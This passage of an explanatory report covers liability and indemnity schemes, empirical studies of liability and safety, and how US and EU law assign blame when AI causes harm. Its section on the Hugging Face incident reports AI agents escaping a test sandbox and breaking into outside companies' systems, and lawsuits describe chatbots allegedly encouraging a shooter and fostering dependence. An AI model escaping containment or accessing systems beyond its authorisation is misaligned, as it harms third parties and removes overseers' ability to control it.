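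Insurers pay nothing in advance for this help, but their customers may have to pay for it later. The Treasury must recover some or all of its money by adding a surcharge to commercial policies across the country, unless the industry's own share of the losses exceeds a threshold of tens of billions of dollars. It must collect 140 percent of the amount it is recovering. If an attack caused $10 billion of insured losses, of which $4 billion fell within insurers' deductibles, the government would pay 80 percent of the remaining $6 billion, or $4.8 billion, and policyholders would later repay $6.72 billion. As with the retrospective premiums for reactors, most of those who pay will have had nothing to do with the loss.

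The insurance industry says it could not offer this cover alone. One of its lobbyists argues, in Hemenway (2026), *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, that terrorists adapt to defenses and that the government keeps data on attempted attacks secret. Insurers benefit from the backstop, but their withdrawal in 2002 supports the argument. Another industry representative says the program has cost taxpayers almost nothing. This is true so far, but only because the Treasury has never certified an attack, not even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

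The program was due to expire at the end of 2027. The Senate voted in September 2026 to extend it to 2034, and the House agreed on December 8 by 379 votes to 23, according to LegiList's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill then went to President Trump for signature.

### Defense contractors

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the president authorize agencies to depart from normal contracting rules when this would help national defense. Agencies use it to indemnify contractors for "unusually hazardous" risks, such as the explosion of missile fuel, which insurers may not cover in full. In 1998 the Army used the law to protect the manufacturer of the anthrax vaccine it was giving to soldiers.

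The contractor must ask for the indemnity, describe the danger and disclose its insurance. The agency head then decides whether to grant it and what insurance the contractor must keep. Victims sue the contractor in the usual way, and the government reimburses it for losses above that insurance. The indemnity doesn't apply if the contractor's senior officials caused the loss through willful misconduct or bad faith, but it can cover misconduct by ordinary employees. Unlike the launch indemnity, this one doesn't depend on Congress providing money after an accident.

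A contractor without an explicit promise of indemnity from the government takes a serious risk. The manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide that the military sprayed in Vietnam, paid $180 million in 1984 to settle claims by veterans. Two of them asked the government to reimburse their share, arguing that it had ordered them to make the product to its specifications. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled that their contracts contained no implied promise to indemnify them.

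The law remains in force, but agencies can refuse to use it. Nuclear contractors have a stronger guarantee, because in 1988 Congress required the Energy Department to indemnify them under every contract that carries a risk of a nuclear accident. The department's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) concludes that there is no adequate alternative to this indemnity.

### How the designs differ

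In the earlier $50 billion example, the company did the safety work under a state indemnity only when the premium fell with the risk. None of these schemes charges such a premium for the protection the government provides. Space launch comes closest, because a safer rocket can have a lower maximum probable loss and so need less private insurance. Most of the others rely on safety rules that the company would have to follow anyway. Under the SAFETY Act, however, officials examine a product specifically to decide whether to protect its seller from liability.

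Laws that protect companies generously can also differ widely in how they treat victims. Vaccine manufacturers have strong protection under both the 1986 law and the PREP Act, but the 1986 law gives injured people a court, a lawyer and a presumption in their favor, while the PREP Act gives them none of these unless they can prove willful misconduct or their injury is on an official table.

| Scheme | Cap | Price charged | Safety conditions | Exception for misconduct | Victim's route to payment |
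|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space launch | None on liability; about $4 billion on government payments | None | FAA license | Government won't pay for the company's willful misconduct | Sue the company; Congress must approve public money |
| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | None | None | Federal vaccine standards | Government could recover its costs from negligent manufacturers | Sue the government |
| Childhood vaccines | $250,000 for pain and suffering; none overall | Tax of 75 cents per disease per dose | Federal license and CDC recommendation | Manufacturers remain liable for defective batches | Claim from the tax-funded program before suing |
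| PREP Act | Full immunity | None | Product must fall under a federal declaration | Willful misconduct causing death or serious injury | Apply to a separate fund within a year |
| SAFETY Act | The insurance that the government requires | None | Government review of the product | Certification fails if the seller deceived reviewers | Sue the seller in federal court |
| Terrorism insurance | $100 billion a year | Nothing in advance; surcharges on policyholders later | None | No federal money for punitive damages | Claim through the insurer |
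| Public Law 85-804 | Usually none | None | Agency approves each indemnity | Willful misconduct or bad faith by senior officials | Sue the contractor, which the government reimburses |

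## Does liability make products safer, and does it slow innovation?

Nuclear power and space launch have had too few accidents to show whether liability makes an industry safer. Small planes, drugs and hospital care injure people far more often, so economists have studied those instead. They usually find a law that changed liability for some products or places but not others, and compare the two groups before and after the change.

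### Small planes after 1994

Victims of an American plane crash could once sue the manufacturer no matter how old the plane was. Thousands of planes from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying, so Cessna, Beech and Piper faced claims over aircraft they had built decades earlier. Annual sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994. That year Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which bars pilots, owners and most passengers from suing manufacturers over accidents involving aircraft over 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats. People on the ground can still sue.

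Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the 18-year cutoff to measure how pilots and owners responded when liability ended. Manufacturers had designed and built the planes past the cutoff at least 18 years earlier, so they could no longer make them safer or more dangerous. Normally, ending liability would also affect manufacturers' behavior, and accident rates alone would not show which group had changed.

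Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the end of liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent. An earlier draft, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), put the fall at about 11 percent, using a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. The fall was almost the same for planes that turned 18 after the law passed as for those already over 18 in 1994. The effect disappeared when Helland and Tabarrok analyzed the data as if the law had passed in 1987.

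Helland and Tabarrok's explanation is moral hazard among the victims. Owners who could no longer collect damages from the manufacturer retired old planes sooner, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The records covered seat belts and inspections only for planes that had crashed, and those planes are unlikely to be typical. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at crashes that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since the pilot's habits should have done little to cause or prevent them.

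It is less clear how many lives this saved. Fear of dying already gives pilots a strong reason to avoid serious crashes, and the 2008 draft found a decline only in minor accidents. Yet it estimated 58 fewer deaths a year by assuming that fatal crashes had fallen at the same rate as all the others. According to Tabarrok, the published version also found a decline in major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure.

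The study's main strength is that it examines planes that already existed, but this means it does not measure whether manufacturers design new planes less carefully when they know their liability will end after 18 years. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against applying the result to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and pilots have unusually good information about safety.

Heavy liability may have made flying more dangerous by discouraging people from buying new planes. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and say this cut sales of new planes by 90 percent. Owners kept flying old planes, and Nelson and Drews estimate that the aging fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Some people turned to homebuilt planes, which crash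 more often. Nelson and Drews attribute nearly all of the lost sales to liability, although the recession of the early 1980s probably contributed.

The law seemed to revive the industry. Cessna's general counsel estimated in 1997 that the company faced fewer than half as many new lawsuits each year as before, and all three manufacturers resumed production of small planes. Pilots' associations had lobbied for the law even though it took away their members' right to sue, apparently because they valued having new planes to buy more than that right.

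### Malpractice reforms and childbirth

Insurance covers nearly all malpractice claims against doctors, and their premiums depend on their specialty and location rather than their own record. A lawsuit still takes up their time and can damage their reputation, so changes in the law may affect how they treat patients.

*First Do No Harm* (Currie and MacLeod 2008) studied how American states' liability reforms affected births between 1989 and 2001. One common reform capped damages for pain and suffering. Another limited joint and several liability, so a patient could generally collect full damages only from a hospital or doctor at least half to blame. The working paper (Currie and MacLeod 2006) compared births in the same counties before and after these changes, using a 10 percent sample from the states that had changed their laws.

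| Reform | Cesarean sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | Up 5 percent | Up 6 percent |
| Limit on joint and several liability | Down 7 percent | Down 13 percent |

*Estimated effects of two malpractice reforms on births.*

Supporters of both reforms expected them to reduce unnecessary treatment by making doctors less afraid of lawsuits. Currie and MacLeod argue that fear of lawsuits was preventing some unnecessary cesareans. Doctors earned about twice as much for a cesarean as for a normal delivery, and the operation could save them time. A cap on damages made unnecessary cesareans less risky for them. The other reform made each defendant's liability depend more on its own conduct, which gave doctors and hospitals a stronger reason to be careful.

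The reforms had no effect on complications that doctors can't prevent, such as a baby in the breech position, which suggests that the other changes came from doctors' behavior. They also had no measurable effect on babies' condition at birth. The result for caps and complications is the weakest, because it becomes much less certain without Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas.

Other research on malpractice disagrees about whether liability protects patients:

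- Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either reforms or malpractice premiums. They suggest that doctors were already taking more precautions than were worthwhile. Premiums are a poor measure of the pressure on any one doctor, however, because they respond slowly to changes in the law and ignore the doctor's own record.
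- Zabinski and Black, in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*, studied hospital patients more generally and found evidence that some non-fatal injuries became more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering.

Small effects would not be surprising, because only one in ten injuries from malpractice leads to a lawsuit, according to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman, 1994).

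### Comparisons between whole states

The broadest claim that less liability saves lives comes from a 2007 study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd. They compared accidental deaths, excluding those involving motor vehicles, in states that did and did not adopt various liability reforms between 1981 and 2000. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012), the economist Kip Viscusi, a critic of American product liability law, cites their study as evidence that reducing liability makes people safer. He reports their finding that the reforms prevented about 24,000 deaths on balance. But accidental deaths have many causes, and states that limit lawsuits may differ from other states in ways that also affect safety. The aircraft study is more convincing because it compares similar planes and shows what their owners did differently.

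Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with states that do not, and found no significant deterrent effect for toxic chemical accidents, chemical releases, medical deaths or several other risks. This finding concerns punitive damages as juries actually award them, which Viscusi finds bear little relation to what Polinsky and Shavell's theory would require. A company can't easily plan for an award that depends so much on the jury.

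### Does liability discourage research?

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) describes a common belief among policymakers that American product liability is burdensome and discourages innovation. Liability could also encourage innovation, since a company facing lawsuits has a reason to look for a safer design.

Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability costs increased manufacturing companies' research spending relative to sales when the costs were low or moderate, but reduced it when they were very high. At the average level of liability costs, the increase was 15 percent, so a company that would otherwise have spent 2 percent of its sales on research would have spent 2.3 percent. Viscusi's explanation is that a company facing very high liability costs may do better to withdraw a product,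 or never introduce it, than to improve it.

Liability was linked more closely to research on products than to research on manufacturing processes. This fits the theory, because courts were increasingly holding companies liable for unsafe designs.

It is hard to tell whether liability led to more research or the reverse. Viscusi and Moore had found earlier that industries with rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to their sales. Companies that do more research may therefore attract more lawsuits, which would produce the same correlation even if liability had no effect on research. Because the study measures spending, it does not show that the resulting products were safer or that customers thought the improvements were worth paying for.

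### Medical devices and vaccines

Galasso and Luo studied malpractice reform by matching patents for medical instruments to the states where the inventors lived. Their summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that patenting was about 14 percent lower when a state capped damages for pain and suffering. Doctors who fear lawsuits may buy new monitors or scanners partly as protection, and a cap reduces demand for such devices. On average, this drop in demand outweighed any encouragement inventors got from the lower risk of lawsuits. But patent counts don't show whether the missing inventions would have helped patients, and some may have served mainly to protect doctors in court.

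Liability reduced innovation when it reached companies that supplied raw materials for medical implants. Vitek, a manufacturer of jaw implants, went bankrupt around 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon. Implants were a tiny part of the market for these suppliers, and they could avoid the risk by refusing to sell to implant manufacturers.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared medical implants with other medical technologies before and after liability risk increased for the suppliers of implant polymers. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but patenting of the polymers themselves did not change significantly. The suppliers could keep inventing materials for other customers, while implant manufacturers struggled without those suppliers. In 1998 Congress protected most suppliers of implant materials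 from liability lawsuits over implants. The study covers a single episode, but foreign reactor manufacturers reacted similarly to India's 2010 liability law.

Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, found that clinical trials for new vaccines increased 2.5-fold after the government adopted policies to promote existing ones. One of these policies, a 1986 law, moved most claims over childhood vaccines into a federal compensation program. The others increased demand directly, by recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants and adding flu shots to Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. The increase therefore combines the effects of lower liability and higher sales, so it does not show how much protection from lawsuits alone encourages research. Finkelstein also found that for several diseases the additional research cost society more than it was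 worth.

### Size, predictability and control

These results conflict less than they appear to, because liability's effect on a company depends on how large the liability is, how well the company can predict it and whether the company controls the risk.

Moderate liability seems to encourage research, but legal costs can make a product with small sales unprofitable even if its maker wins every case. According to Econlib, the drug company G. D. Searle spent $1.5 million in one year successfully defending four lawsuits over its Copper-7 contraceptive device. That was almost 14 percent of the device's $11 million in annual sales, and Searle stopped selling it.

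Sudden changes in liability can also drive companies out of a market. *The National Implications of Liability Reforms for General Liability and Medical Malpractice* (Viscusi and Born, 1994) reports that American businesses' premiums for general liability insurance rose from $6.5 billion in 1984 to $19.4 billion in 1986. Motels removed diving boards, towns closed playgrounds, and most vaccine manufacturers stopped production. Yet the law professor George Priest found no increase in the danger of products that would explain the higher premiums. A company whose premiums triple for reasons unrelated to its safety record learns little about which precautions are worth taking.

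Uncertainty is a particular disadvantage for new products. Viscusi asked a group of state judges to choose between two drugs on behalf of a pharmaceutical company. The old drug was known to kill one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true risk could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Although the new drug was probably safer, 57 percent of the judges preferred to market the old one. They explained that a company gets less blame for a familiar danger than for a new one. In another of Viscusi's experiments, mock jurors punished a company for carefully weighing the costs and benefits of a safety improvement, even though it had followed the government's method. Real trials may turn out differently, but a company that expects such reactions has a reason not to put its risk assessments in writing.

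Liability also works badly when it falls on someone who can do little about the danger. Aircraft manufacturers could not stop the owner of a 30-year-old plane from flying at night, and suppliers of Teflon did not design the jaw implants made with it. *Unintended Consequences of Products Liability* (Helland, Lakdawalla and colleagues, 2014) found a related problem with prescription drugs, which is that when the law put more liability on manufacturers, doctors bore less of it and prescribed more drugs. A manufacturer that sells nationwide may not change its product when only one state changes its law, so the main effect can be less cautious local doctors.

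### Why these studies don't settle the case of rare catastrophes

The first obstacle is that catastrophic accidents are rare. American general aviation had 1,778 accidents in 1993 alone, enough to detect a moderate change in the rate. By contrast, the facility from the earlier examples has a 1 percent chance each year of a $50 billion accident. If a new liability rule reduced that chance by 13.6 percent, a researcher comparing equal periods before and after the rule would need almost 400 accidents in the first period to distinguish the improvement from luck. Even with 100 such facilities, that would take nearly 400 years, and the second period would be just as long.

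The studies also mostly concern companies and doctors who could pay for the harm they caused, or had insurance that would. They leave open how much a judgment-proof company would spend to prevent a catastrophe, and how much difference compulsory insurance would make.

Liability costs are also a poor guide to such risks. A company with a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster will usually pay nothing in damages. By Viscusi and Moore's measure, it could appear to have low liability costs and so belong among the companies that liability encourages to do more research. But its managers might be basing decisions on the small chance of ruin, or ignoring it completely.

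In most of these studies, people also knew, at least roughly, what had caused the harm. Investigators examine plane crashes, and hospitals record complications. With a new technology that has never caused a disaster, the company may not know which precautions would prevent one, and victims may struggle to prove what went wrong.

The most persuasive evidence that less liability can improve safety depends on victims being able to protect themselves. Pilots could inspect their planes or avoid flying at night, but people living near a reactor can't make it safer by giving up their right to sue. The evidence about companies leaving a market is easier to apply to catastrophes because it can be gathered before one happens. General Electric threatened to stay out of nuclear power before any commercial reactor had caused a major accident.

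## Who can be made to pay today when an AI system causes serious harm?

AI has no equivalent of the Price-Anderson Act. Congress has not capped the liability of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) or required them to carry insurance. An American harmed by an AI system has to sue under general rules, mostly state tort law, that courts developed for cases involving consumer products and employee negligence. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to cover software, and the new version applies from December 9, 2026.

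The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The same article quotes Gabriel Weil, who warns that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

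### Negligence

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 RAND primer by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, explains how American law might apply when AI models cause harm or people use them to cause it. In his 2026 article, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main ground for liability in both cases. Negligence is the broadest ground because it covers even training, testing and storing a model that the company never sells. A claimant might argue, for example, that a reasonable developer would have monitored the model more closely.

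A developer can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals are no more careful. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found a lack of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo at risk. Kierans and colleagues conclude that courts may already treat voluntary standards, such as the federal government's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence of what care is reasonable.

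It can be hard to show what a developer did wrong when its own engineers can't explain why a model behaved as it did. Ramakrishnan wants courts to borrow a rule from product liability for these cases. Under this proposal, which is not current law, a jury could hear a case without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something closely resembling a crime or a deliberate wrong. Ramakrishnan is also working on the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, a project begun in 2024 to draft principles that may guide judges.

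Ramakrishnan fears that liability will discourage developers from investigating new risks, since whatever they find could help a claimant. But in *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), three lawyers who advise companies, recommend writing down a risk assessment before weakening any safeguard, because the record can be an effective defense against a charge of recklessness. Such a record probably helps a company that acted on what it found and hurts one that didn't.

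New state safety laws don't necessarily give victims another way to sue. Only the state attorney general can enforce Illinois's law on frontier developers, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging AI Legal Risks* (2026).

### Is a model a product?

Product liability would in principle spare claimants from having to prove carelessness, but it applies only to products, and courts have usually not counted services, ideas and images as products. In 2002 a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim over the video game Mortal Kombat, which had allegedly inspired a player to stab someone.

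*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the leading case on AI liability. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot on the company's Character.AI app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included characters designed to behave like people and a failure to check users' ages.

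The ruling also matters to developers whose models run inside other companies' products. Garcia sued Google too, alleging that it had supplied technology and computing power for the chatbot. The judge let her pursue Google as the maker of a defective component (Rinkerman, 2026, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*).

*Garcia* is a weak precedent, though. The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so she assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and the parties settled before an appeals court could review her decision. Her ruling also doesn't fill the gaps in product liability, which Ramakrishnan says fits several activities poorly, including storing a model, releasing it as open source and using it inside the company. If a model causes harm during testing, for example, the developer hasn't yet sold anything.

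### Abnormally dangerous activities and employers

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would cover testing, but courts would have to extend it to AI. They usually reserve this rule for uncommon activities. Few companies train frontier models but many people use them, so the outcome may depend on which activity the court considers. A developer could also argue that negligence is the proper rule because better safeguards would remove most of the danger. The law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress at a Senate hearing in September 2026 to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), which suggests that courts do not already apply it.

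The rule that makes employers pay for their employees' negligence doesn't cover AI agents. Weil's explanation, reported in the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, is that models are neither people nor employees. A company could therefore owe nothing for an act by its AI agent that it would have to pay for if an employee did it.

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to establish a ground for liability, such as negligence, and the defendant can argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

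### Crimes, causes and financial losses

Courts are reluctant to make a company pay for someone else's deliberate crime unless the company should have foreseen and guarded against it. *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, filed in May 2026 over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, tests this. The suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the accused gunman and helped him plan. It claims negligent entrustment, the rule that covers lending a car to someone plainly unfit to drive. It also claims that ChatGPT should have alerted a human who could have called the police. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

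Causation can be just as hard to prove. If an attacker could have found the same instructions in a library, the developer can argue that its model made no difference. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a claimant may need to link the harm to a specific decision by a system that nobody can fully interpret and that may have changed since. The developer usually holds the best evidence, such as conversation logs and test results. American claimants can demand these records, but generally only after their case survives an early motion to dismiss.

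The largest gap in liability may be purely financial loss. Suppose an AI agent disables a payment network for a week, and 100,000 shops that have no contract with the developer each lose $20,000 in sales, or $2 billion in total. Nobody is hurt and no property is damaged, so in most states the shops would struggle to recover anything by suing for negligence. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow such claims if the model's behavior closely resembled serious human wrongdoing.

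Customers have more options because they can base a claim on what the company promised them. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026) describes a Californian who says he relied on defective confidentiality agreements and accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how reliable ChatGPT's advice was. But the contract may limit what a customer can recover.

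### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as it protects films and video games. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, and the settlement left the question open. Even if the output is speech, a claim about a missing age check may survive, because the company could add one without changing what the chatbot may tell adults.

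Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from being held liable as the publishers of information that someone else provided. It's a much better defense for a social network that hosts a user's post than for a company whose model wrote the harmful text. A developer might still claim protection when its model repeats or summarizes other people's material.

Social media cases show how claimants can get around Section 230 by challenging a product's design. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said their platforms had harmed her mental health. The judge had distinguished decisions about publishing content, which Section 230 might protect, from features such as the timing of notifications. Quinn Emanuel expects courts to apply the same distinction to AI.

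### What did AI companies change after people sued?

The parties in *Garcia* announced their settlement on January 7, 2026, and kept most of the terms secret. By then Character Technologies had changed its app. In December 2024, two months after Garcia sued, it announced a separate model for teenagers and reminders about time spent on the app. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters.

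In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that it designed the model behind ChatGPT in ways that fostered psychological dependence. *Raine v. OpenAI* extends the product liability argument from companion apps to a general-purpose chatbot. OpenAI denied causing the death and said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. It announced parental controls a week after the parents sued and introduced them at the end of September 2025. Quinn Emanuel's July 2026 survey reports no ruling or settlement.

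These changes came soon after the lawsuits, but the companies were under other pressure at the same time:

- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025.
- California passed a law on companion chatbots that October.
- Two senators introduced a bill to ban minors from using AI companions on October 28, the day before Character Technologies announced its own restriction.
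- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met OpenAI's leaders and found them responsive, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

OpenAI had also announced reminders to take breaks about three weeks before the Raines sued. Its parental controls are the most plausible effect of a lawsuit, because they followed quickly and addressed the complaint directly. But the same lawsuit drew the attention of newspapers and officials to the death, so even here it's hard to separate the fear of paying damages from the fear of bad publicity or new laws. The aircraft study could compare planes on either side of an 18-year cutoff, but there are only a few AI companies, and they all face the same regulators and press.

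More lawsuits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts eight new suits by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in one week of October 2026.

Another suit seeks to prevent harm rather than win compensation for it. Claims Journal reported in November 2026 that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models under California's law against unfair business practices. That law requires private plaintiffs to show that they themselves lost money or property, which is difficult when the main harm lies in the future. The case is too new to have produced a ruling or any change in the companies' behavior that could reasonably be traced to it.

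### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it. The incident shows how several bodies of law can each fail to cover a serious intrusion.

| Who could sue OpenAI | Ground | Main obstacle | Possible result |
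|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Federal hacking law | Proving that OpenAI intended the access | Damages |
| Hugging Face | California hacking law | Proving that OpenAI acted knowingly | Damages and a court order |
| Hugging Face | Negligence | Losses may be purely financial | Damages |
| Users, if the models reached their data | Negligence | Proving actual harm | Damages |
| State of California | Public nuisance and unfair competition | Proving danger to the public or misleading statements | Court orders and penalties |

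The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seems the most obvious law for Hugging Face to sue under. It makes hacking a crime and lets victims sue for their losses, but they must show that the defendant violated the Act, and its main offenses require intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or intentionally damaging one. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' hacking skills, but it says it was trying to keep them inside the test. No court has yet decided whose intent counts when an AI agent breaks into a computer.

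Cohen and colleagues suggest using a clause that covers recklessly caused damage. They argue that a company takes a known risk if it removes safeguards from a capable model and leaves it some connection to outside networks. But the clause also requires the access to be intentional. They cite the creator of a self-replicating program that spread across university and military computers, whose conviction a court upheld in 1991, and a carmaker that allegedly damaged vehicles with a remote update. In both cases, people meant their software to reach other people's machines. The Act also expressly bars civil suits over negligently designed software, so OpenAI could argue that a badly built test environment falls under that exclusion.

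The UK's 1990 hacking law may have a similar gap. *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, raises the question of whether it should be an offense to negligently or recklessly release a system that could cause real harm online.

In September 2026 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the group relies on the rule that stops OpenAI from using its models' autonomy as an excuse. The computer crime statute still requires the company to have acted knowingly. The nonprofit must also explain why it can sue over someone else's computers, since the statute gives the right to damages to the computers' owner. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

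Negligence seems the better ground for Hugging Face, because it doesn't require intent. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on November 16, alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the intrusion, and that it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state proves this, OpenAI will find it hard to answer a negligence claim by calling the intrusion unforeseeable. Hugging Face would still need to persuade a court that the cost of investigating and repairing its systems was more than a purely financial loss. Product liability would help less, since the models were experimental and OpenAI had not sold them.

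California's suit wouldn't compensate Hugging Face. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 for each violation (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control once, but $2.5 billion if it found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them.

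OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson said that since the incident the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The incident, the publicity and the state's subpoena in September all came before California's suit and could explain these steps. A company may also act when it isn't the one in trouble. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organizations, two of which hadn't noticed.

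### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, which settles the question that *Garcia* left open. The company that develops an AI system counts as its manufacturer and is liable for defects even if it took reasonable care. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the system's importer or the developer's authorized representative in the EU. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity.

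The directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive, which didn't mention software, still governs earlier products. But a substantial modification, even one made through a software update, can bring an existing product under the new rules.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product may change as it continues to learn. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

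The first is a duty to disclose evidence. Suppose a family in Lyon sues over a chatbot that they believe worsened their daughter's illness. If the family shows that its claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, such as its safety tests. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The duty matters more in Europe than in the United States, because many European courts otherwise give claimants little access to the other side's documents.

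The second is a set of presumptions, which the developer can try to rebut:

- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It can presume either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely.

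The directive also addresses some of the other obstacles that victims face in the United States. If a criminal exploits a defect in an AI system, the criminal's share of the blame does not reduce the developer's liability to the victim. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products, but the new one does not.

The directive still leaves out many of the losses a large AI accident might cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. Property and data used purely for professional purposes don't count. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive, because it is a company and OpenAI had not put the models on the market. The shops in the payment network example would also get nothing.

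It is also unclear how far the directive covers a chatbot's bad advice, because software counts as a product under the directive but information does not. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because its health column gave a reader harmful advice. A chatbot developer could cite that ruling, and a claimant could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the advice.

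Each of the 27 member states has to write the directive into national law by December 9. They generally can't give victims more or less protection than it provides. But under certain conditions they can remove a defense that lets developers escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time made the defect impossible to discover. That choice could determine who bears the loss when frontier AI causes harm, because its developers often discover new kinds of failure after release. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible.

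In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion to the directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems and let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what the system did. It could have helped businesses as well as individuals, and applied to careless deployers as well as developers. The Commission gave up on it in early 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on national law, which varies widely. For example, French courts can award damages for purely financial loss caused by carelessness, while German courts usually can't.

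## How do AI companies shift liability by contract?

The law determines what an AI company owes when its model causes harm, but the company's contracts with its customers can change who ultimately pays. These contracts limit what a customer can claim from the company and determine which of the two pays when a third party sues. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have broadly similar standard terms. Each promises to cover its business customers against copyright claims but leaves them to bear most other losses.

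### What customers can recover

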